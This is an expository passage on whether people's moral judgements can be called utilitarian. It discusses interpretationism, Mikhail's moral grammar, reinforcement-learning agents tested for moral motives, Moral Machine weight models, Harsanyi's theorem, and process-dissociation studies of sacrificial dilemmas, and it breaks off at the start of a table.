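Interpretationists would give less weight to what goes on inside Paul and Nina. They hold that to have certain beliefs and aims is to be interpretable as someone who has them. For Donald Davidson, the right interpretation makes the best overall sense of what a person says and does. David Lewis defended a similar view, but he also thought that mental states are defined by their causes and effects. Daniel Dennett put the most emphasis on prediction. He held that anything really has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. On a simple extension of this view to ethics, if utilitarianism is the best compact predictor of someone's judgements, that is enough for the theory to guide them.

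Nina is a counterexample to interpretationism if the only judgements that count are her hundred verdicts. Paul's twenty numbers predict those verdicts perfectly and are much more compact than her list, yet they have nothing to do with how she reaches them. Quine was happy for grammarians to choose any system that yields the right sentences, preferably a simple one, but he was talking about fitting. An interpretationist can reply that a good interpretation has to predict everything Nina does, including how she learns and changes her mind. That is fair, but the interpretationist then has to rely on the same experiments as Evans.

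Ties between models are harder to interpret. Suppose one model predicts a woman's verdicts from the total well-being each act produces, and an equally simple model predicts them from how much the people affected would resent the act. Each model gets 90 of her 100 verdicts right, but they make their mistakes in different cases. Their predictions therefore differ in 20 cases, and her verdicts match each model in ten of those. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett accepted that two interpretations could differ like this, even in what they predict, with no deeper fact making one of them correct. Evans would expect there to be an answer, because something causes her verdicts, whether it is well-being, resentment or a mixture. On both views, the first model's 90% accuracy is not enough to make her a utilitarian. Researchers can only discover a tie like this by fitting the rival model, which they often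 don't do.

### Mikhail's moral grammar

The legal scholar and philosopher John Mikhail has made the most detailed attempt to attribute unspoken moral principles to ordinary people. He models his theory on Chomsky's linguistics. According to *Universal moral grammar* (2007) and *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), the mind first converts a description of a case into a structure that separates the agent's goal, the means and the side effects. It then applies principles to that structure, including a prohibition on intentional battery (harmful contact without consent) and a version of the doctrine of double effect.

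Part of Mikhail's evidence is that three- and four-year-olds already use intentions to distinguish acts with the same result, and treat hitting someone as a different sort of violation from wearing pyjamas to school. Mikhail thinks that children have been taught too little for teaching to explain this, as Chomsky had argued about grammar.

Further evidence comes from pairs of dilemmas that differ as little as possible. In Loop, the man's body stops the trolley. In a variant, a heavy object stops it, and a man who happens to be standing in front of the object dies. The number of deaths is the same, and in both cases the bystander only throws a switch, but the man's death is a means in Loop and a side effect in the variant. Marc Hauser, Mikhail and their colleagues put these cases to visitors to a website and reported the results in 2007. A little over half thought diverting the trolley was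 permissible in Loop, compared with nearly three-quarters in the variant. Most people who judged such cases differently couldn't give a reason that distinguished them.

Because the two cases are so similar, this is much better evidence for sensitivity to means and side effects than the contrast between Switch and Footbridge, which also differ in personal force. The missing explanations fit Chomsky's intermediate kind of guidance. It's less clear that people follow the doctrine of double effect. The difference is under 20 percentage points, so a modest aversion to plans that depend on someone's death would explain it about as well as a principle. Matthew Liao and colleagues also found in 2012 that people's verdicts on Loop depended on which case they had read before it. Mikhail could treat this as interference with an underlying competence, as linguists treat the grammatical mistakes of tired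 speakers. But this defence would be stronger if there were results like Paul's, in which people who changed their minds about what counts as a means also changed their verdicts on cases nobody had discussed with them.

### Utilitarians who don't calculate

A grammar that guides someone helps explain how they put sentences together, but a moral theory can guide people without being their method of making choices. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, used the distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure to answer critics who thought act utilitarianism was unworkable. Bales (1973), in *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?*, the Polish version of the article, explains the critics' arguments at length. One is that if you stop to compare the consequences of saving and not saving a drowning man, you have in effect decided not to save him. The other is that calculating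 is itself an act, so a consistent calculator would first have to calculate whether to calculate, and so on for ever. Both arguments assume that utilitarians have to calculate before they act. As a criterion of rightness, the theory only requires the act with the best consequences, which is unlikely to be calculating when a man is drowning.

Many utilitarians therefore recommend making decisions in some other way. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare argued that people should usually rely on simple principles from their upbringing, and use utilitarian reasoning mainly to choose those principles. Hooker argues in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), Railton worried that morality could estrange people from their feelings and from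 one another. *The Alienation Objection* describes his solution as a "sophisticated consequentialist", who is committed to leading an objectively consequentialist life but not especially concerned with thinking like a consequentialist. Someone like this might visit a friend in hospital out of affection, or refuse to push the man off the footbridge without first counting how many people would be saved.

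Conversely, people who calculate well-being need not be utilitarians. A hotel owner may carefully add up the comfort of all her guests because contented guests come back and she wants to make a profit. The presence or absence of such sums in a transcript of someone's reasoning therefore doesn't establish whether they are a utilitarian.

Finding out what keeps the procedure in place would be more informative. Suppose a doctor follows a rule of never lying to patients, then becomes convinced that the rule generally makes people worse off. If she is a utilitarian of Hare's type, she should conclude that medical schools ought to teach a different rule, even if she still feels guilty when she lies. If the hotel owner learns that her guests have nowhere else to stay, she will probably stop counting their comfort. Reactions like the doctor's could take months, so they might never appear in a ten-minute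 survey of dilemmas.

Cocking and Oakley (1995) describe Railton's commitment along these lines, as a disposition that governs a relationship without being a motive within it. They object that the disposition is itself a threat to friendship. Even if they are right, the distinction between criterion and procedure helps describe people only if those people have such a disposition. Otherwise anyone whose habits happen to do some good could be called a utilitarian who decides by rules, and no evidence would count against the label.

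### Persistence at a cost

In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) tried to identify artificial agents' motives from behaviour alone. Their starting example is a charity volunteer who may only want to impress a date. One could test this by sending the date to work elsewhere or by making the shifts longer. They reason that people who act for a moral reason should be less deterred as the behaviour becomes more demanding. But some people persist at everything, so Mao and colleagues set two conditions for calling one agent's behaviour more moral than another's. The agent must be less deterred by added demands when the behaviour is morally relevant, and must respond normally to them when the behaviour is morally neutral.

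They tested the idea with reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. A tall agent and a short agent gather fruit in a simple two-dimensional world. The tall agent can reach and eat any fruit. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit, can't reach the trees, and fails in 70% of its attempts to pick from shrubs. The tall agent helps if it picks a yellow fruit that the short agent has failed to get and drops it for the short agent to eat. A desert of varying width separates the yellow fruit from the red, so a wider desert means more time without food for a tall agent that goes to help.

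Mao and colleagues gave the tall agent a modified reward:

$$r'_{\text{tall}} = r_{\text{tall}} - \beta \max(\tilde r_{\text{tall}} - \tilde r_{\text{short}},\, 0).$$

Here $r_{\text{tall}}$ is the reward for eating, and $\tilde r$ is a running total in which older rewards gradually fade. The second term penalizes the tall agent for being ahead of the short agent. The experiment used three tall agents, A, B and C, with $\beta$ equal to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, trained in deserts up to 15 units wide and tested in deserts up to 20 units wide. Agent A consistently helped more than B as the desert grew, and C stopped helping as soon as there was any extra cost.

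The order of the agents matches the size of the penalty, so the test detected a difference the researchers had built in, even at distances the agents had not encountered in training. But Mao and colleagues did not run the morally neutral comparison, and they say they can't yet conclude anything about the agents' moral cognition. Agent A might just be inflexible. The researchers doubt that the agents would notice and change their behavior if the short agent were removed.

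Another problem is that the tall agent goes without fruit while crossing the desert, which also reduces its lead. Under the formula, an agent that is ahead and misses a fruit worth 1 avoids a penalty of $\beta$, so A immediately loses only 0.25 while C loses 0.75. Agent A may therefore help over longer distances partly because it loses less on the journey, not because it is less sensitive to losses.

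The motive in the formula isn't utilitarian either. If the running totals are 10 for the tall agent and 6 for the short one, A incurs a penalty of 3, whereas totals of 2 and 2 incur none, although both agents have far less fruit. A utilitarian agent would also respond to its own rising losses, because they count as much as the other agent's gains. It would help only as long as the short agent gained more than the helper lost. To test for utilitarianism, one would have to look at the distance at which helping ends.

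## Is a decision rule that adds up weights utilitarian?

Many statistical models of moral judgement add up weights, much as utilitarians add up well-being, and researchers often call the total "utility". The models resemble utilitarianism in form, but whether they are utilitarian depends on what the numbers in the sum stand for.

### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of data for such models comes from the Moral Machine, the website whose visitors also answered the trolley cases. Its main feature was a game about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, and a different group of characters dies in each case. Visitors answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the two outcomes. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.6 million of these decisions, made by about 2.3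 million people in 233 countries and territories.

Each group had one to five characters from a cast of twenty, which included a girl, an elderly man, a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. Each session had 13 dilemmas: one was completely random, and the other 12 tested species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status twice each. The website also randomised which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

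Randomisation let Awad and colleagues measure the effect of each characteristic without assuming anything about how people combine them. In the age dilemmas, for example, a younger group always faced an older group of the same size. The average effect of age is the share of younger groups that visitors spared minus the share of older groups they spared, averaged over everything else that varied. It was 0.49, so visitors spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time. The method still assumes that answers don't depend on the order of the dilemmas or on which outcome appears on the left.

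The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to spare people who were crossing legally, people of higher status, fit people and women, but these effects were smaller. They only slightly preferred that the car stay on course rather than swerve, with an effect of 0.06, or a split of 53% to 47%. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mainly East Asian and Islamic countries, and much stronger in a cluster of mainly Latin American ones.

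The visitors chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word on what societies want. The format may also have produced some of the preferences. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argue that people appear to want lives treated unequally because of the trolley-style choices, and they support this with several studies that used a different format. Someone who thinks a car should ignore age can't express this view by choosing between a child and an old man.

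In their supplementary material, Awad and colleagues call the comparison of larger and smaller groups "Utilitarianism". To create these dilemmas, the website put the same types of character on both sides and then added at least one more character to one side. A visitor might have to choose between a doctor and a girl on one side and a doctor, a girl and an elderly man on the other. Any visitor who attaches some value to each character therefore has a reason to spare the larger group, even if they think one doctor is worth ten homeless people, and this reason is consistent with most moral theories.

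### From average effects to weights

Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, who later worked on the Moral Machine, used "utilitarian" in a different sense in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), to describe cars that minimise deaths even if this means sacrificing their own passengers. People approved of such cars for others but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. Minimising deaths is the "fewest deaths" theory, which gives every human life a weight of 1. It coincides with utilitarianism if everyone at risk has the same amount to lose and nothing else is at stake.

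In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Richard Kim, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) let the weights vary and provide a rule for deciding new dilemmas. An average effect isn't such a rule, because it shows how often visitors spared a certain kind of character. As Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) describe it in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, the model assumes that respondents decide in a utilitarian fashion and infers the "utility" they attach to characteristics such as being young or female. It uses Bayesian methods to estimate a probability distribution for each utility instead of a single number, then combines individuals' distributions into one for a whole region. The utilitarian form is therefore an assumption of the model, not a finding about the respondents. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker add that utility in this sense measures only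 what people prefer, perhaps out of prejudice, whereas the utilitarian's utility is something valuable in itself, such as happiness.

A simplified version shows how a model of this kind works. Let $V(A)$ be the sum of the weights of the characters in group $A$. The probability of sparing $A$ and sacrificing $B$ is

$$P(\text{spare } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V(A) - V(B))}}.$$

If the sums are equal, the probability is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as $V(A)$ exceeds the other sum by a larger margin. Suppose the weights are 1.4 for a child, 1.0 for an adult and 0.6 for an older person. One child then counts for slightly more than two older people, 1.4 against 1.2, and the rule spares the child with probability 0.55, even though sparing the child means that two people die instead of one. Against three older people, the probability falls to 0.40.

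The absolute size of the weights has no moral meaning here. If they were ten times as large, the child would still be worth seven-thirds of an older person, but the rule would spare the child over the two older people with probability 0.88. Larger weights make the choices follow the sums more consistently. Economists use the same formula for choices between products. Under the usual interpretation, which Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics*, each option has a value that depends on its features, plus a random term for everything the model leaves out.

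### Can a utilitarian count a child for more?

Utilitarian impartiality applies to units of well-being, so deaths can count differently if some people lose more by dying. A rule that would let two people die to save one can therefore be impartial in the utilitarian sense, even though it may seem to violate equal consideration. The German ethics commission on automated driving took a stricter view of equal consideration in 2017 and ruled out any distinction based on personal features such as age.

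One way to measure the loss is to count the years of life each victim had left. Suppose each year is equally good and has a weight of 0.02. The weights of 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6 then correspond to 70, 50 and 30 more years, which is about right for people aged 10, 30 and 50. For victims of these ages, the rule could be impartial.

However, few people would describe a 50-year-old as elderly. If the older people in the dilemmas have 12 years left, counting life-years would give each a weight of only 0.24, and one child would outweigh five of them. A weight of 0.6 would then be too high for a utilitarian who counts life-years and too low for anyone who counts all lives equally. It would fit a compromise in which each life has a weight of about 0.43, plus about 0.014 for each remaining year. This rule gives a child with 70 years left a weight of 1.4, an adult with 41 years left 1.0, and the older person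 0.6. The weights would also fit the views of someone who never thinks about life-years but regards children as innocent, or believes that everyone should have the chance to grow old.

More generally, a weight can combine two quantities:

$$v_k = a_k \ell_k,$$

where $\ell_k$ is the well-being that a victim of type $k$ loses by dying, and $a_k$ is how much each unit of that person's well-being counts. Utilitarianism requires $a_k$ to be the same for everyone. But choices between victims reveal only the product $v_k$, so a child's weight of 1.4 could reflect a large loss that counts normally or a normal loss that counts extra.

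A researcher could separate them by changing the loss while keeping the type of victim the same. If a child has an illness that leaves only one year to live, a rule based on life-years would reduce the child's weight from 1.4 to 0.02. The Moral Machine had no such characters, so we can't tell from its data whether visitors would have reduced the child's weight in the same way.

The preference for executives over homeless people raises the same problem. A utilitarian could suggest that executives support more dependants, or that sparing people who cross legally encourages others to obey the signals. But someone who has already seen the weights can make up explanations like these for almost any set of weights.

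### A prohibition inside a sum

The rule so far depends only on who dies. Suppose we add a weight of −20 to the total for swerving, because swerving means actively killing someone. Five children are in front of the car and one older person is in the other lane. Swerving would save the children, so its total is $7 - 20 = -13$, compared with 0.6 for staying on course. The new weight lowers the probability of swerving from over 99.8% to about one in 800,000.

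No group in the Moral Machine had more than five characters, so the website's dilemmas could hardly distinguish this rule from an absolute ban on swerving. If everyone is an adult and one person is in the other lane, the rule favours swerving only when more than 21 people are ahead. Many deontologists hold a view with this structure, on which killing to save more lives is wrong unless the number saved is very large.

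The Moral Machine's visitors clearly did not all give swerving a weight of −20, since its average effect was so small. But the average would be the same if 6% of them always left the car on course and everyone else had no preference about swerving. Awad and colleagues mention "let the car always go onward" as a simple rule that visitors could have adopted.

The table applies four sets of weights to two dilemmas. In the second, five adults are in front of the car and one adult is in the other lane.

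| Rule | Child, adult, older person | Swerving | One child or two older people | Five adults or one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lives | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | Spares the two older people | Swerves |
| Age-weighted | 1.4, 1, 0.6 | 0 | Narrowly favours the child | Swerves |
| Age-weighted, with a penalty | 1.4, 1, 0.6 | −20 | Stays on course, whoever is ahead | Stays on course |
| Misanthropic | −1, −1, −1 | 0 | Spares the child, so that more people die | Stays on course, so that more people die |

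All four rules, including the misanthropic one, add up weights and favour the option with the higher total. A rule's additive form therefore can't show that it is utilitarian. An additive rule can count things other than consequences, count consequences other than well-being, or give some people's well-being more weight than others'.

The additive model does put some limits on people's answers, because each feature has to make the same contribution whatever else is in the dilemma. If one adult joins the child and another joins the two older people, the difference between the groups' total weights is still 0.2, so the probability of sparing the child's group should still be 0.55. The model is wrong about anyone whose answers change in a case like this, for example because they start to consider what proportion of the people would survive.

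Smeele and colleagues consider additive models risky for moral choices, partly because people may respect a patient's right to care even if this reduces the total benefit. But an additive model can give that right a weight, just as it can give one to a ban on swerving. Their other objection, that people often rely on rules of thumb and emotions, is more serious. For example, someone who ignores the number of victims whenever a child is among them doesn't give each victim a fixed weight.

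### Harsanyi's theorem

One famous argument for adding up doesn't depend on fitting a model to anyone's choices. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about *prospects*, which are possible outcomes with probabilities attached. It relies on a way of measuring utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives an example in which you like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana has a utility of 1 and a coconut has a utility of 0. If you are indifferent between a strawberry and a 50–50 chance of a banana or a coconut, the strawberry's utility is 0.5.

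This only works if the ranking of prospects satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. The ranking must cover all prospects, contain no cycles and have no sudden jumps. It must also satisfy *independence*: if one prospect is better than another, it remains better when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. Harsanyi's theorem, as Greaves states it in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, concerns a fixed population and has three assumptions:

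- The ranking of prospects as better or worse overall satisfies the axioms.
- For each individual, the ranking of prospects as better or worse for that individual satisfies them too.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the *ex ante Pareto* principle.

It follows that one can choose the individuals' utility scales so that the overall value of a prospect $p$ is

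$$V(p) = \sum_i \sum_x p(x)\, u_i(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$ and $u_i(x)$ is its utility for individual $i$.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk make the proof intuitive with two people, Ann and Bob, who may each receive a fruit they like or a coconut. In one prospect, a coin toss decides whether both get the better fruit or both get coconuts. In another, it decides which of them gets the better fruit while the other gets a coconut. Each person has the same chances in both prospects, so by the Pareto principle, the prospects are equally good. Since the first assumption allows us to calculate expected values,

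$$\tfrac{1}{2}V(\text{both}) + \tfrac{1}{2}V(\text{neither}) = \tfrac{1}{2}V(\text{only Ann}) + \tfrac{1}{2}V(\text{only Bob}).$$

If $V(\text{neither})$ is 0, the value of both people getting the better fruit equals the value of Ann getting it plus the value of Bob getting it. An egalitarian might reject the Pareto principle here, because the first coin toss always leaves Ann and Bob equally well off and the second never does.

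Harsanyi's theorem allows some people to count more than others. Each person's utility scale has an arbitrary unit, so Ann's scale could have larger numbers just because her well-being has more weight. Greaves agrees with critics that Harsanyi established, at most, a weighted form of utilitarianism. To remove the weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being.

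### Is the sum a sum of well-being?

Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that even an equally weighted sum of utilities need not be a sum of well-being, and John Weymark later formalized the objection. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility ranks a person's possible lives correctly, but the differences between the numbers come from attitudes to risk. The theorem does not imply that these differences match the differences in well-being.

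Suppose that two people could have well-being of 0 and 9, or 4 each. Utilitarianism favours the unequal outcome, because 9 is greater than 8. But suppose that the utility of a life is the square root of its well-being. Then Harsanyi's sum favours the equal outcome:

$$\sqrt{0} + \sqrt{9} = 3, \qquad \sqrt{4} + \sqrt{4} = 4.$$

A view that ranks outcomes in this way is a kind of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. It satisfies all of Harsanyi's assumptions and the principle of impartiality.

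The square root also makes a person cautious about risk. A guaranteed well-being of 4 has a utility of 2, whereas a 50–50 chance of 0 or 9 has an expected utility of only 1.5, even though its expected well-being is 4.5. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think Sen is right that Harsanyi needs a further assumption, which they identify as *Bernoulli's hypothesis*, the claim that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when it has more expected well-being. Given this hypothesis, Harsanyi's assumptions and impartiality lead to utilitarianism. But the hypothesis also implies that a 50–50 gamble between doubling someone's well-being and wiping it out is as good for them as keeping what they have, which is hard to believe.

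Greaves questions whether there was ever a separate quantity of well-being that Harsanyi's sum could fail to measure. She suggests that before decision theory, the way people used "well-being" determined which lives were better than others and supported rough comparisons of gains, but didn't pick out one exact scale. She compares this to asking whether a cubic package that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which is meant. On this view, Harsanyi could stipulate that differences in well-being are differences in utility, which would make a vague word more precise without changing what it is about.

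On this view, the example of 0, 4 and 9 assumes what is in dispute. If the only exact scale is utility, the three lives have well-being of 0, 2 and 3, and the equal outcome has the greater sum. A critic has to explain why the third life's well-being is 9 rather than 3.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe a method that asks whether moving from one life to another is as large an improvement as moving between two other lives. If people could make such comparisons consistently and precisely, they would have a scale that doesn't depend on risk, and it might differ from their utilities. Greaves regards her conclusion about the meaning of "well-being" as tentative. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) was not persuaded by earlier defences of Harsanyi. He conceded that John Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he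 and Sen had ignored, but he did not think it gave a compelling moral reason to treat differences in utility as meaningful.

### Weights from strangers

Greaves's reply is much less helpful for the weights in models of the Moral Machine. Harsanyi's utilities come from what is better or worse for each individual, so they rank that person's possible lives correctly. The weights come from strangers' choices about who should die. Suppose the same woman could be crossing on a green light or a red one. Visitors were less likely to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally, so her weight would be lower on red, but she would lose just as much by dying. We can't stipulate that the weight measures her well-being, because Greaves insists that stipulations respect existing usage, and usage isn't vague in this case.

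The gaps between the weights also have a different source. Visitors to the Moral Machine knew exactly who would die, so their choices contain no information about risk. In the logistic rule, a gap is large when people nearly always choose the same way, whether or not they think much is at stake. Because the model pools everyone's answers, a small gap may just mean that people disagree.

A weight against swerving doesn't fit Harsanyi's assumptions. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people is in front of the car and which is in the other lane. Each has a 50% chance of survival whether the car stays on course or swerves. If nothing else affects them, the Pareto principle implies that the two policies are equally good, but a rule that gives swerving a weight of −20 strongly favours staying.

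Part of Greaves's reply does apply here. If visitors were judging how much each victim would lose, it would be unfair to object that 7 to 3 is not the exact ratio between a child's loss and an older person's, because there may be no exact ratio. But one would first have to show that visitors were judging how much each victim would lose.

A researcher could do so by first measuring the losses separately, perhaps by asking people how much each victim would lose by dying, and then estimating how much weight each unit of loss gets. A utilitarian rule would give everyone's losses the same weight, and would give no weight to status, traffic lights or swerving except where they affected someone's well-being. If people thought that the child would lose 70 good years and the older person 12, the weights of 1.4 and 0.6 would imply 0.02 for each of the child's years and 0.05 for each of the older person's.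 A rule that seemed to favour the young would then give each year of the older person's life two and a half times as much weight as each year of the child's.

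## Do answers to sacrificial dilemmas measure utilitarianism?

Researchers need a separate measure of the well-being at stake to tell whether a fitted weight is utilitarian. Psychologists who study sacrificial dilemmas have mostly used the simpler method of counting how many sacrifices a person accepts and treating a higher count as a sign of a more "utilitarian" outlook. But callous people also get high scores, so researchers have looked for ways to separate concern about outcomes from indifference to harm.

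### How accepting a sacrifice became "utilitarian"

The psychologist Joshua Greene did more than anyone to establish the label. In a 2001 study in *Science*, he and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged "personal" moral dilemmas, like Footbridge, and "impersonal" ones, like Switch. This work led to the dual-process theory of moral judgement. Greene summarises the theory in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*: automatic emotional responses drive "characteristically deontological" judgements, while controlled cognitive processes drive "characteristically utilitarian" ones.

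Greene calls a judgement "characteristically utilitarian" if the natural way to justify it is in utilitarian terms, for example by saying that it's better to save more lives. This definition rightly leaves out what caused the judgement. Greene's theory is a hypothesis about what causes these judgements, and it would be trivially true if a judgement only counted as utilitarian when it came from weighing costs and benefits. Greene also doesn't think that ordinary people are utilitarians. Caviola and Greene discuss ways in which human psychology departs from what utilitarianism prescribes in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*.

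The idea of a natural justification is the weak point. Guy Kahane argues in *Sidetracked by trolleys* that ordinary morality already gives weight to numbers and lets people break a rule in an emergency to prevent great harm. Very few people agree with Kant that it's wrong to lie even to prevent a murder. Almost everyone therefore recognises "it saves more lives" as a reason, including people who think morality has many aims besides well-being.

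Some of the original dilemmas had no utilitarian option. One asked whether it was appropriate to murder an annoying architect, which no utilitarian would recommend, yet some later studies still classified a "yes" as utilitarian. In others, the sacrifice also saved the respondent's own life, or the victim would have died anyway, or the victim had caused the danger. Each of these gives people a reason to accept the sacrifice that is unrelated to maximising well-being. Later researchers often kept only the dilemmas that divided opinion. This excluded the architect dilemma, but it also excluded one in which a surgeon can kill one person and use his organs to save five, because almost everybody condemns the killing. Kahane thinks the surgeon dilemma separates utilitarians from their opponents very well.

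Greene's definition also limits what he can conclude. According to *Switching Tracks?* (Everett and Kahane, 2020), the most ambitious version of dual-process theory treats deontology and consequentialism as philosophical expressions of two psychological patterns. But if his definition covers every judgement that one could defend by counting lives, the process behind those judgements may have little to do with why anyone becomes a utilitarian.

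### Four studies of callousness and concern

In 2011, Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro reported that people who accepted more sacrifices scored higher on psychopathy, Machiavellianism (a manipulative, cynical outlook) and a sense that life is meaningless. If accepting sacrifices measures utilitarianism, and utilitarianism is correct, then the people with the best moral judgement tend to score higher on these traits. Bartels and Pizarro concluded that the measure was flawed.

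Kahane and colleagues followed this up in 2015 with four online studies of Americans. They asked whether lay people who accept sacrifices at least lean towards impartial concern for everyone, rather than whether they accept utilitarian theory. Such a leaning should show up in their answers to other moral questions.

In Study 1, 194 people judged four dilemmas like Footbridge and rated the acceptability of business misconduct, such as an underpaid executive padding his expenses by about $3,000 a year. Acceptance of sacrifices correlated with primary psychopathy (r = 0.29), a callous and selfish trait that varies in the general population, and with leniency about the misconduct (r = 0.25). These correlations are modest, with psychopathy accounting for about 8% of the variation in acceptance and leniency for about 6%. Leniency is also ambiguous, because a utilitarian might reject conventional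 rules about property for unselfish reasons.

Study 2 therefore used measures on which selfish people and utilitarians should differ. Its 283 participants imagined receiving a $100 bonus and said how much they would give to a charity for people in poor countries if their employer doubled the gift. Those who accepted more sacrifices said they would give slightly less (a correlation of −0.12) and were slightly more likely to agree that it's irrational to act against one's own interest (0.16). When the researchers controlled for psychopathy, accepting sacrifices was no longer linked to donations in either direction. Participants also accepted more sacrifices when these would save their own lives as well as other people's.

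In Study 3, 190 people answered questions based on the writings of utilitarian philosophers. They were asked, for example, whether rich people in the West should help the poor abroad and whether people should make sacrifices for future generations. Their answers correlated at 0.49 with hypothetical donations but at 0.01 with acceptance of sacrifices in the dilemmas. With a sample of this size, the second result is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.13 and 0.15. The study doesn't exclude a weak relationship, but it's hard to reconcile with the idea that both sets of answers measure one general trait.

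People might favour helping the global poor in principle but think aid doesn't work. For Study 4, Kahane and colleagues therefore wrote seven new cases that made the benefits explicit, such as a choice between saving one life at home and saving several abroad, and gave them to 232 people. Answers to these cases were again almost unrelated to answers to sacrificial dilemmas. Participants could also donate some of a real $1 bonus, but how much they gave was unrelated to either set of answers. The average gift was 36 cents and 41% gave nothing, so the donations may have been too small to reveal a relationship.

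Study 4 also found that people higher in psychopathy were less likely to think that one should make sacrifices for strangers, but more likely to favour the greater good over family and country. They may just care less about their families, so an impartial answer, like a sacrificial one, can reflect indifference rather than utilitarianism.

### Separating concern from indifference

Counting how many sacrifices a person accepts places them on a single scale from "deontological" to "utilitarian". *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, a 2024 meta-analysis, points out that this assumes anyone who moves towards one response moves away from the other. But people might care a great deal about both outcomes and harm, or very little about either.

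Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski addressed this in 2013 with *process dissociation*, a method from memory research. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* explains that the method compares cases where two processes favour the same response with cases where they conflict. Conway and Gawronski wrote two versions of each of ten moral dilemmas. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* describes one pair, in which townspeople are hiding from soldiers and a baby is about to cry and give them away. In the *incongruent* version, the soldiers will murder everyone they find, so smothering the baby leads to a better outcome. In the *congruent* version, the soldiers will only force the townspeople to do hard labour, so concern for outcomes and aversion to harm are both supposed to favour sparing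 the baby.

The model makes an assumption about how people reach each answer. With probability $U$, a person chooses whichever option has the better outcome. When this doesn't happen, aversion to harm settles the matter with probability $D$, and the person rejects the harm. In the remaining cases the person accepts it. If $r_c$ and $r_i$ are the rates of rejecting harm in congruent and incongruent dilemmas, then

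$$r_c = U + (1-U)D, \qquad r_i = (1-U)D.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $U$, and rearranging the second gives $D$:

$$U = r_c - r_i, \qquad D = \frac{r_i}{1-U}.$$

Suppose Ruth rejects harm in 85% of congruent dilemmas, such as whether to smother the baby to avoid hard labour, and in 45% of incongruent ones. Then $U = 0.85 - 0.45 = 0.40$ and $D = 0.45/0.60 = 0.75$. Leo also rejects 45% of the incongruent harms, but only 50% of the congruent ones, so his $U$ is 0.05 and his $D$ is about 0.47. Both accept 55% of the incongruent harms, so they would get the same score on the old measure. But the number of lives at stake greatly affects Ruth's answers and hardly affects Leo's.

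### What the new scores answered

In 2018, Conway and colleagues, including Greene, used process dissociation to re-examine the work of Kahane and colleagues in seven studies, two with philosophers and five with lay people. They reproduced many of the earlier results when they counted accepted sacrifices in the usual way. But when they separated the two parameters, antisocial traits went with a lower $D$ and not with a higher $U$, so callous people accept more sacrifices mainly because harm bothers them less.

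In a written exchange in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Conway and Kahane agree that dilemmas don't reveal whether lay people are utilitarians or deontologists. Returning to these findings, Conway reports that antisocial traits even predict a slightly lower $U$. People who care about being moral tend to score high on both parameters. On the old measure, their concern for outcomes and their aversion to harm cancel out, so a moral concern that affects both can appear to have no effect. Kahane and colleagues had controlled for psychopathy, but that can't reveal this pattern, because the measure itself combines the two opposing tendencies.

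In the studies of philosophers, which used data from 273 people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy, consequentialists were especially likely to accept sacrifices. Conway calls it a non sequitur to infer that lay people who accept sacrifices are consequentialists too. Suppose that 90% of utilitarians and 55% of everyone else accept a particular sacrifice. If 30% of a group are utilitarians, 41% of those who accept it will be utilitarians. If 2% of the group are utilitarians, only 3% will be. Someone who accepts the sacrifice is therefore much less likely to be a utilitarian if they are a member of the public than if they are a philosopher.

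Conway and colleagues rebutted the charge that accepting sacrifices reflects only callousness, but they didn't show that it reflects a general commitment to the greater good. As Everett and Kahane point out, even $U$ was uncorrelated or negatively correlated with thinking that affluent people should do more for the global poor or that we should protect future generations from climate change. Conway and colleagues themselves describe $U$ as a commitment to minimising harm locally, so the two groups agree more than the titles of their papers suggest.

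$U$ also fails to distinguish utilitarians from many of their opponents. The table gives the scores of five people whose answers are perfectly consistent. They all agree that the congruent harms make things worse overall.

| Respondent | Rejects congruent harm | Rejects incongruent harm | $U$ | $D$ |
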